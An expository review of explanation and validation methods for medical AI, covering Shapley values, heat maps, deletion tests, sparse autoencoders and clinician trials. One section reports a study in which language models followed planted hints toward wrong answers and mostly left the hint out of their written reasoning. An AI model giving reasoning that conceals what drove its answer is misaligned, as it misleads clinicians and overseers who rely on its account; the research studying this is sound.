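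A system can also be reliable in general but unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose a model is right about 60% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 99% of everyone else. It is then right about 95% of patients overall. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will be too confident in the model's result for someone in that group. She needs to know which groups the testers examined separately, and they can examine only the groups they think of.

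The output also affects what the test justifies her in believing. When most of a system's alarms are false, an alarm can justify a belief about the patient's risk, but not the belief that the patient will fall ill.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. They imagine a system that reliably detects when a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors who accept the same estimate could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

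Durán and Jongsma conclude that a doctor must be able to discuss the options and their consequences with a patient, but need not explain the algorithm. Holm disagrees about decisions that doctor and patient make together. He accepts that validation alone can sometimes justify a doctor's deferring to a system, but thinks that a patient choosing between treatments also needs to know why the system favours one of them. Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much extra life justifies a given amount of pain. Durán and Jongsma's position is therefore more convincing for the baby's risk of infection, to which doctors can apply their own values, than for a ranking of cancer treatments, which may already reflect someone else's.

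### Validation instead of explanations for single patients

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021. According to Holm, they see some value in post hoc explanations for developing fair and reliable systems, but don't want doctors to use them to justify acting on a single output. A heat map may colour part of a lung red without showing what about that part affected the result. The doctor has to guess, and she will probably assume the system responded to whatever she finds important.

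They propose "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, to show that patients do better and that the system doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups. This is close to London's standard, but adds an explicit fairness requirement.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mostly to images. If an explanation of a prediction from hospital records picks out a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can consider whether it makes sense for the prediction to depend on them. She may also notice a fault that the developers missed and report it. But an explanation she understands may still be wrong about how the model made its prediction, so she could also report a fault that isn't there.

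### Is a model like a drug?

Defenders of opaque systems often compare them with drugs, as Joel Dudley did when discussing Deep Patient. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They argue that this trust rests on clinical trials and on institutions that people believe will protect them. They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it, and can make them trust it less. Their example is an imagined system for allocating donated organs that is simple, fully disclosed and otherwise fair, but marks patients down for driving a red sports car.

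The comparison with drugs works best for a model that has been through the same kind of trial, and most have not. Genin and Grote noted in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021) that most studies were retrospective and done outside clinics, and that researchers had run only a handful of randomised trials. Lunde later searched authorised devices and found that few had been tested on patient outcomes.

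Past records are a poor substitute for randomised trials, particularly for detecting unnecessary treatment. Suppose a model identifies 100 small tumours as dangerous, surgeons remove them, and all 100 patients are alive ten years later. The record would look just as good if 90 of the tumours had been harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such unnecessary treatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence cannot. In a trial, researchers would randomly assign patients to care with or without the model. If the patients treated with the model had more operations but no fewer deaths, the model would be causing overtreatment.

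A hospital may learn less from even a good trial of a model than from one of a drug. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can prevent this by freezing the model, but the conditions the model learned from may still change. In their example, a model learns that people who live near a toxic factory are more likely to have a severe form of cancer. Suppose a patient with an unclear scan normally has even odds of severe cancer, and living near the factory triples those odds. The model correctly estimates a 75% risk for a patient with an unclear scan who lives near the factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the true risk falls to 50%, but the frozen model still estimates 75%.

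Drugs can lose their effect too, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. But a hospital's records also depend on how its staff order tests and enter codes, so a model may receive quite different data in New York and Copenhagen, even though lithium acts on much the same body chemistry in both. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

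Cinà and colleagues also object that doctors don't treat all medical tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. Durán and Jongsma draw the opposite lesson from MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. The two claims are compatible if the hospital can call on someone who does understand the scanner. But an engineer who knows how an opaque network was built may still be unable to say why it misread a particular image.

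The high failure rate of drugs creates a further problem for London's argument. He notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and takes this as a sign that medical theories are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues think it is a reason to be careful about starting many trials of tools that nobody understands. They suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before trials begin.

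Some invented numbers illustrate what this could achieve. Suppose developers have 400 models, of which 40 help patients and the rest are useless. A trial passes 80% of the helpful models and, by chance, 5% of the useless ones. Then 32 helpful models and 18 useless ones pass, so 36% of the models that pass are useless. If developers could first discard half of the useless models, only 9 useless ones would pass, making up 22% of those that pass. But they would have to recognise a useless model from its explanation, and London's examples suggest they could get this wrong. Radical mastectomy seemed plausible, and a model that had found a real but unknown sign of cancer might seem implausible.

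### The double-standard dispute

One argument for this view is that doctors can't fully explain their own judgements, so we shouldn't demand more from a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, supports this explanation. The team thinks people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

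Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to worry that AI should be more transparent.

The first premise is stronger than it may look. A researcher can delete quetiapine from a patient's file, run the network again and see exactly how the score changes. A psychiatrist can't forget that she saw the drug, and her guess about what she would have concluded without it may be wrong. She can, however, say which medical principles support her conclusion, and a colleague can dispute them.

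Hill attacks the second premise. One reason to doubt it is that equally opaque decision-makers can differ in how much harm their hidden mistakes could do. A doctor's odd habit of judgement affects her own patients, but a model may repeat an equally odd habit in 200 hospitals. Another reason is that developers can choose how to build a model, while nobody can redesign a doctor's brain. Cinà and colleagues argue that if developers can make a tool transparent without unacceptable drawbacks, they should, whatever people accept from doctors or drugs. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

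London also has a double standard, since he would require a model to go through prospective trials and continuing audits, which no individual doctor has to pass before making a diagnosis. This is reasonable, partly because, as he says, a model's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's. Both sides can therefore agree to ask more of machines than of people, but they disagree about whether to ask for explanations or tests.

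### Deep Patient against London's conditions

Deep Patient's makers published it as research three years before London set out his conditions. The table compares what they reported with what he would require for use on patients.

| Condition | Did Deep Patient meet it? |
|---|---|
| A named task | Partly. The team tested it on new diagnoses within a year, but meant its 500 numbers to serve many purposes. |
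| Data that suit the task | Doubtful. The files had counts of laboratory tests without results, and the outcome was a doctor's diagnosis, not the start of an illness. |
| Several data sets | No. All the records came from one hospital system. |
| Known limits | Partly. Results for separate diseases showed that it did badly on some, such as high blood pressure. |
| Trial against current care | No. The team tested it on old records and did not compare it with doctors. |
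| Audit after adoption | No. It appears never to have guided care, so there was nothing to audit. |

Deep Patient did not fully meet any of them. It became famous for its opacity, but by London's standard, doctors would have had no good reason to rely on its scores even if each one had been perfectly explained. The same would be true of a readable model built from the same files and tested only as far as Deep Patient was.

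## Do explanation methods show what a model computed?

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong about some patients, since otherwise it could replace the model. Experiments can test how often such explanations are wrong, and how badly. If an explanation attributes a score to one part of a patient's data, a researcher can change that part and see whether the score changes as expected. Researchers have run such tests on methods that credit individual inputs, on heat maps, on features inside networks and on the reasoning that language models write. The results depend on the explanation method, and often on how the researchers set up the test.

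### Shapley values

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 60%, compared with 10% for someone with no abnormal findings. The patient has two findings, A and B, which together account for the extra 50 percentage points. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players, and the same method can divide the 50 points between A and B. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built it into SHAP in 2017, which is now one of the most widely used explanation programs.

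The method adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the estimate. In this example, the model gives 20% for A alone and 30% for B alone.

| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they always add up to the total. For n inputs, the value of input i is:

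φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use a faster approximation.

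A second model gives 10% with neither finding, 30% for A alone, 40% for B alone and 60% for both. Here A always adds 20 points and B always adds 30, so the Shapley values are the same as before. If finding B turns out to be a clerical error, the first model's estimate drops to 20% and the second's to 30%. A doctor who subtracts B's 30 points from 60% gets the right answer only for the second model, and she can't tell from the Shapley values which model she has.

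Shapley values also depend on what "without A" means. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program has to fill the gap, for example with a typical value or with values from other patients. The toy network from earlier gives a score of 1 to patients who have exactly one of high blood pressure and a drug for it, and 0 to everyone else. If the program compares a patient who has both with someone who has neither, each finding adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, so both get a Shapley value of 0. The drug appears not to matter, although her score would be 1 without it. If the program compares her with someone who has untreated high blood pressure, the drug gets −1. Both values are correct, but they measure the drug's contribution relative to different patients.

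This is one reason explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The paper argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods filled the gaps in the same way and measured the same quantity, which they often don't. But that doesn't help a doctor much. If her hospital changes its explanation software, the main reason given for a patient's score may change even though the model hasn't.

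### Making a heat map

The simplest heat maps use gradients. The gradient for a pixel measures how much the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program computes this for every pixel and colours those with the largest gradients most strongly.

Grad-CAM, a popular refinement, works near the end of the network, where a set of coarse maps records how strongly different patterns appear in each part of the image. It combines these maps as follows:

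heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Each A is one of the maps, and each α is the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. If two maps have the values 4 and 3 at some spot, with weights α of 0.5 and −0.2, the heat there is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the scan.

LIME, another common method, blacks out random regions of the image, records the network's score each time, and fits a simple formula that gives each region a weight. It needs no access to the network's internal workings.

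Methods that use gradients or cover parts of an image can miss parts that are important. Suppose a scan shows two tumours, either of which is enough for the maximum score. The score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the strengths of the two tumours and both equal 1. Making either tumour slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so both have a gradient of zero. Covering one tumour completely doesn't change the score either, and someone would have to cover both to lower it.

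*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) reports a similar result with LIME. When an image consisted entirely of tumour, LIME gave every region a low weight, because plenty of tumour always remained after it blacked out some of the regions.

### Does the map depend on the model?

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published an influential test of heat maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image networks and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of what the network relies on should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, a method known for its crisp pictures, produced almost the same maps even with the upper layers randomised.

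In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image. Some methods again produced maps that looked much like those from networks trained on correct labels. They also compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A map that neatly outlines a tumour may therefore look convincing only because it traces edges in the image.

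A method that passes these checks may still highlight the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than other radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

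This comparison measures whether a map shows where the disease is, whereas a faithful map shows what the network relied on. If a network identifies pneumonia from a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful map should highlight that corner, and it would match the radiologists' outlines poorly. A poor match may therefore result from a flaw in either the method or the network.

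A good match does not prove faithfulness either, though papers still treat it as proof. *ViTCNN* describes a network for detecting cervical and breast cancer. An expert checked some of the network's heat maps and confirmed that they fitted known signs of disease, and the paper concludes that the network relies on clinically meaningful regions rather than the background. But the expert could confirm only that the maps highlighted diseased tissue, which they could do even if the network did not use that tissue. Such maps may still influence people. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that maps of this kind were linked more clearly to clinicians' opinions of a system than to their decisions.

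### Deletion tests

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted pixels, brightest first, and measure how far the network's score falls. Researchers often report the average fall from the original score over all the steps. If a score of 0.9 drops to 0.6, 0.3 and then 0.1, the falls are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average is about 0.57. A higher average suggests a more faithful map.

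Da Silva ran this test on three networks that detect the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue, and also compared the maps with pathologists' outlines. The second column of the table is for the most accurate network and gives the area shared by the map and the outline as a fraction of the total area they cover together. The third column gives the average deletion result across all three networks.

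| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a newer version of Grad-CAM) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP was the most faithful method by the deletion test, but its maps ranked third in similarity to the pathologists'.

Da Silva also measured how much the methods agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of methods scored between 0.52 and 0.71. Two maps that highlight equal areas would therefore share about 52% to 71% of the highlighted area. Da Silva describes the more similar methods as converging, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of them highlight. That seems optimistic, because two maps that each covered a random half of the image would score about 0.5. The lowest score could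 therefore be close to chance, depending on how much of the image the maps covered.

The comparison with pathologists used only images in which the network had correctly found cancer, but doctors probably need a reliable explanation most when the network is wrong. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested heat maps for networks that flag at-risk heartbeats on electrocardiograms. For one network and one method, the median faithfulness score was 0.698 for the beats the network correctly flagged and −0.092 for those it missed. Other gradient methods had similar gaps. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because the network's score for a missed beat is already low and can't fall much further. Either way, a hospital can't assume that maps that pass the test on detected cases also explain the missed ones.

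Deletion causes another problem. An X-ray with a grey hole in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because the image has become strange and not because it has lost important information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found this problem in tests on breast MRI scans. When the researchers filled the deleted areas with a fixed brightness, the heat map methods did about as well as covering areas at random. When they instead blocked the network from using those areas without changing the image's brightness, the methods differed more and their ranking changed.

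*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which proposes a competing approach, turns this into a definition in which an explanation is faithful only if it predicts how altering the input changes the network's output, and if the network was trained on alterations of that kind. By this standard, gradient methods usually fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes when people want to know about large ones, and deletion methods usually fail the second.

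Researchers can also score a deletion test in several ways. One measures how much the output changes when the highlighted parts are removed. Another measures how well the credits predict the size of changes to the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little without the name of the test.

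### Features inside the network

Shapley values and heat maps treat the network as a single unit and estimate which inputs mattered. Some researchers instead try to identify what the numbers inside the network stand for, the information missing for Deep Patient's feature 212.

One tool is the concept probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a named concept, such as pneumonia, from a network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this distinction for features inside language models, where switching off a feature that closely tracks a behaviour may have little effect on that behaviour.

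Another tool is the sparse autoencoder. Unlike Deep Patient's autoencoders, which compressed a long list into a short one, it turns a network's internal numbers into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each of the few nonzero entries will stand for something a person can recognise.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied this to a network with 14.5 million weights trained on coded hospital records. They turned each set of 384 internal numbers into 3,072 features, of which only 16 could be active at a time. In the network's first layer, nearly half of the features responded to only one code. Deeper in the network, a typical feature responded to about 30 codes. One was most active for high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and for a raised white blood cell count. It predicted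 death better than any other single feature.

When Sainsbury and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, only 21% of these deeper features reappeared. Two teams studying the same network could therefore end up with largely different lists of what it contains. This makes the features less promising as the kind of explanation Deep Patient lacked.

They also tested whether the features affected the network's output. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises a test result called INR, and the network had learned this link. The team switched off features that responded to high INR and measured how much the link changed. In three of four experiments, the change was larger than the average change from switching off randomly chosen features. But in all four it was within the range of the random results, so the effect could have been chance.

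Finally, the sparse features lost information. The table gives the AUC for predicting death from the network's original numbers, from the sparse features, and from simple counts of the codes in a patient's record.

| Records | Original numbers | Sparse features | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 208 hospitals, first 48 hours | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Intensive care, one hospital, first 48 hours | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
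| Outpatients, first year | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.785 |

On two of the three sets of records, the sparse features predicted death less well than counting codes, which requires no neural network. The outpatient result is based on only 41 deaths. Even so, the sparse features leave out too much of what the network had learned to fully explain how it makes predictions.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed a sparse autoencoder for intensive care records whose features each cover a few measurements over a particular stretch of time. A language model gave the features names, and four clinicians rated them as plausible. In deletion tests on five networks, the method outperformed the other methods on four. Yeo and colleagues made the test more realistic by replacing each deleted reading with the patient's nearest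 other reading of the same kind. But they had also trained their feature selector to pick features whose removal lowers the network's score, which is close to what the test measures. Most of the other methods had no such training.

Work on images has similar gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used about 910,000 CT and MRI images. An AI model described 100 features from each of two networks, and a second copy of the model picked the right description out of five for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other. Guessing would give about 20 for each. No clinician checked the descriptions. The scans excluded diseased cases, so the study found features for body parts and scan types but not for illnesses.

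Like Adebayo's team, Wesp and colleagues also included a network with random weights. A sparse autoencoder could sometimes reconstruct the random network's numbers almost as accurately as a trained network's, even though its numbers were of little use for recognising anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder's features mean anything.

The most practical use so far may be removing features that shouldn't matter. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for features that revealed which of two scanners had produced an image of prostate tissue. They blanked out these features and trained a model to predict whether the cancer would return. On images from four preparation methods not used in training, the average AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after they blanked out 3,500 of 3,840 features, and it fell for one of the four methods. This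 is some evidence that the features carried information about the scanner, but removing them had little effect on predictions.

People can also combine the two approaches by using SHAP to estimate which internal features mattered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the credit SHAP assigned to each of 116 features with the measured effect of changing that feature directly. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect and essentially zero for its direction, meaning whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

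### Reasoning that language models write

When asked a medical question, a language model will often write out several steps of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving its answer. This explanation looks more like Swartout's ideal of a justified recommendation than any heat map does. But the steps are also output from the model, and they may not match what produced the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to quote the part of the question that each step of their reasoning relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

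Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the written reasoning often doesn't determine the answer. The evidence is weak, because the remaining clues may be enough for the same answer, just as covering one of two tumours may not change a score. One of their questions describes a baby boy with repeated infections, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells, all signs of the same rare syndrome. A model that used all three clues could still answer correctly without the silver hair.

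They also report that blanking out text turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong. But the first rate is based on very few questions, because ChatGPT got only about 8 of the 100 wrong. Overall, accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Their second experiment is more convincing because they knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a one-sentence hint to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The researchers used a program to search for these mentions, so they may have missed some subtle ones.

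In a third experiment, however, the models were hardly any more likely to choose B after seeing worked examples in which B was always the right answer. Because the examples barely affected the models' answers, there was little influence for the written reasoning to leave out, and the result is weak evidence about whether that reasoning is faithful.

The paper also describes a 2025 experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Every model they tested became much less accurate. If the models had worked out the diagnosis by the steps they usually write, they should have found that it was missing from the options. The result suggests that they relied partly on recognising familiar pairs of questions and answers.

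All these tests involve changing a model's input and observing its output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside general-purpose language models instead. They identified internal concepts that were active both when a model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly, then switched them off and measured how much less likely the original answer became. The effect varied by network layer, and the similarity of the concepts did not reliably predict its size. So even when the same concepts are active in both cases, researchers still have to intervene on them to find out whether they affect the answer.

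A doctor can check the reasoning in a model's explanation as she would a specialist's advice, however the model reached its answer. But she can't assume that the explanation mentions every factor that influenced the answer. If a referral letter contains another doctor's mistaken diagnosis, for example, the model might repeat it and present it as a conclusion from the symptoms.

### What the Deep Patient team could have learned about schizophrenia

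The Deep Patient team could have avoided the nameless features by estimating Shapley values for the encoders and the random forest together, as if they were one model. For each patient with a high schizophrenia score, a program would list the diagnoses, drugs, tests and topics from the notes that contributed most to the score. If antipsychotics and psychiatric terms dominated the lists across thousands of patients, that would support the hypothesis that the system was picking up what doctors already suspected. If the top items had no obvious link to psychiatry, the hypothesis would look weaker, and researchers would have something new to study.

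The team could then have deleted the top items and run the system again. Deep Patient suits this test better than most networks, because its encoders were trained on records with some items blanked out. But they also learned to fill in those items, so if the team deleted only quetiapine from a patient's file, the encoders might produce nearly the same 500 numbers from her other psychiatric records, and the score would hardly change. Someone could wrongly conclude that the drug didn't matter. To avoid this, the team would have to delete every item related to her psychiatric care at once, and they would probably need a psychiatrist to identify those items.

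Suppose they did so, and some patients still had high scores because of repeated visits for poor sleep. Poor sleep might be an early symptom of schizophrenia. Or people who see a doctor often might be more likely to have their schizophrenia diagnosed that year. Deep Patient would compute the same score in either case, so the team would need the kind of outside evidence Sullivan asks for.

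## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Tests of faithfulness can't settle whether explanations improve decisions. An inaccurate explanation might still help a doctor, for example by making her look again at part of a scan, and an accurate one might mislead her if she reads too much into it. Hatherley and two co-authors claimed that post hoc explanations can make a doctor and a system more accurate together. Researchers test such claims by asking clinicians to diagnose cases with and without explanations.

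These experiments have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from images. When the sonographers could also see a model's estimates, their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7, an improvement that came from the advice. A study that compares doctors who have both advice and an explanation with doctors who have neither therefore can't measure what the explanation adds.

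Results also depend on whether the advice is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, leads to over-reliance, in which a doctor follows wrong advice. A doctor can also under-rely on a system by rejecting correct advice. An explanation may reduce one of these errors while increasing the other, and an average over all cases can hide this.

### How a persuasive explanation can backfire

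*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects separately in 623 members of the public. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. They answered with and without a model's prediction, and the researchers chose the images so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

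| What people saw | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The model was right on ten of the 12 images, so the average effect was still positive, at (10 × 4.8 − 2 × 6.5) / 12 = 2.9 points. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, written explanations would do more harm than good when it was right less than about 58% of the time.

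The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation correctly described the mole's two halves as not matching. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded convincing to someone who didn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by about 21 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with a written explanation (17.7 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

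In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Xu suggests that a clinician catches a bad explanation because she "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training. But the doctors' scores were low, so they may have followed bad advice as readily as the public did without becoming less accurate. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway loses no accuracy by accepting a different wrong answer.

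Xu and colleagues tried to measure deference more directly by counting a participant as deferential if she gave correct answers only when the AI was right. By this measure, medical students deferred more often than the doctors. But the measure partly reflects how little a person knows about skin diseases, so the comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems. If the AI gave wrong advice on two images, a doctor with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored it completely would still miss both about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). She would then count as deferential if she got any of the other images right.

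### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Specialists start from a much higher level, so an experiment can detect both gains and losses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that names the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and shows where they appear. Dermatologists trusted this system more than one that gave only a diagnosis, and were more confident in their own answers. Their accuracy rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). If explanations had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

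A second experiment did find a gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images with the AI's advice alone, then again with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Over 16 images, that gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

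The order of the two phases makes it hard to attribute this gain to the explanations. Every dermatologist saw the advice with explanations second, and some may have corrected a mistake simply because they looked at the image again. A fairer test would have given a second group advice without explanations both times, or shown half the dermatologists the explanations first.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

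The format of a language model's explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. The first group had no AI. The second received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third received its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth received a single diagnosis from it with step-by-step reasoning.

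| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped them spot GPT-4's mistakes. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis less often with the full reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with almost no explanation.

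Better advice could explain part of the 7.2-point difference. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it more accurate, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received a correct diagnosis in 16 cases instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this restriction excludes the cases in which AI made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage.

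The results for the ranked list are a clearer warning, because the list came with more over-reliance even though offering alternatives looks like a safeguard against overconfidence. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named diagnoses assume the list is complete and stop considering others. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in different formats, and some mistakes may have been harder to notice.

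### When doctors reject correct advice

GPT-4 alone did better than any of the four groups of radiologists, so the groups with AI would have scored higher by copying its answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a wider gap in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 can give reasons on request, so having reasons available was not enough for the doctors to benefit from its accuracy.

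The best evidence that explanations can reduce such under-reliance comes from a trial on brain scans. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the results from The Lancet Digital Health. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each read the scans without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, describe what appears to be the same trial. They held the three sessions at different times and randomised the order, so a second look at the scans can't explain the results as easily as in the melanoma experiment.

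In this trial, readers made more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. One reason may be that correct advice was four times as common. Over 50 scans, a reader gets 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. If she rejects 10% of the correct predictions and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, she makes four mistakes of the first kind and three of the second.

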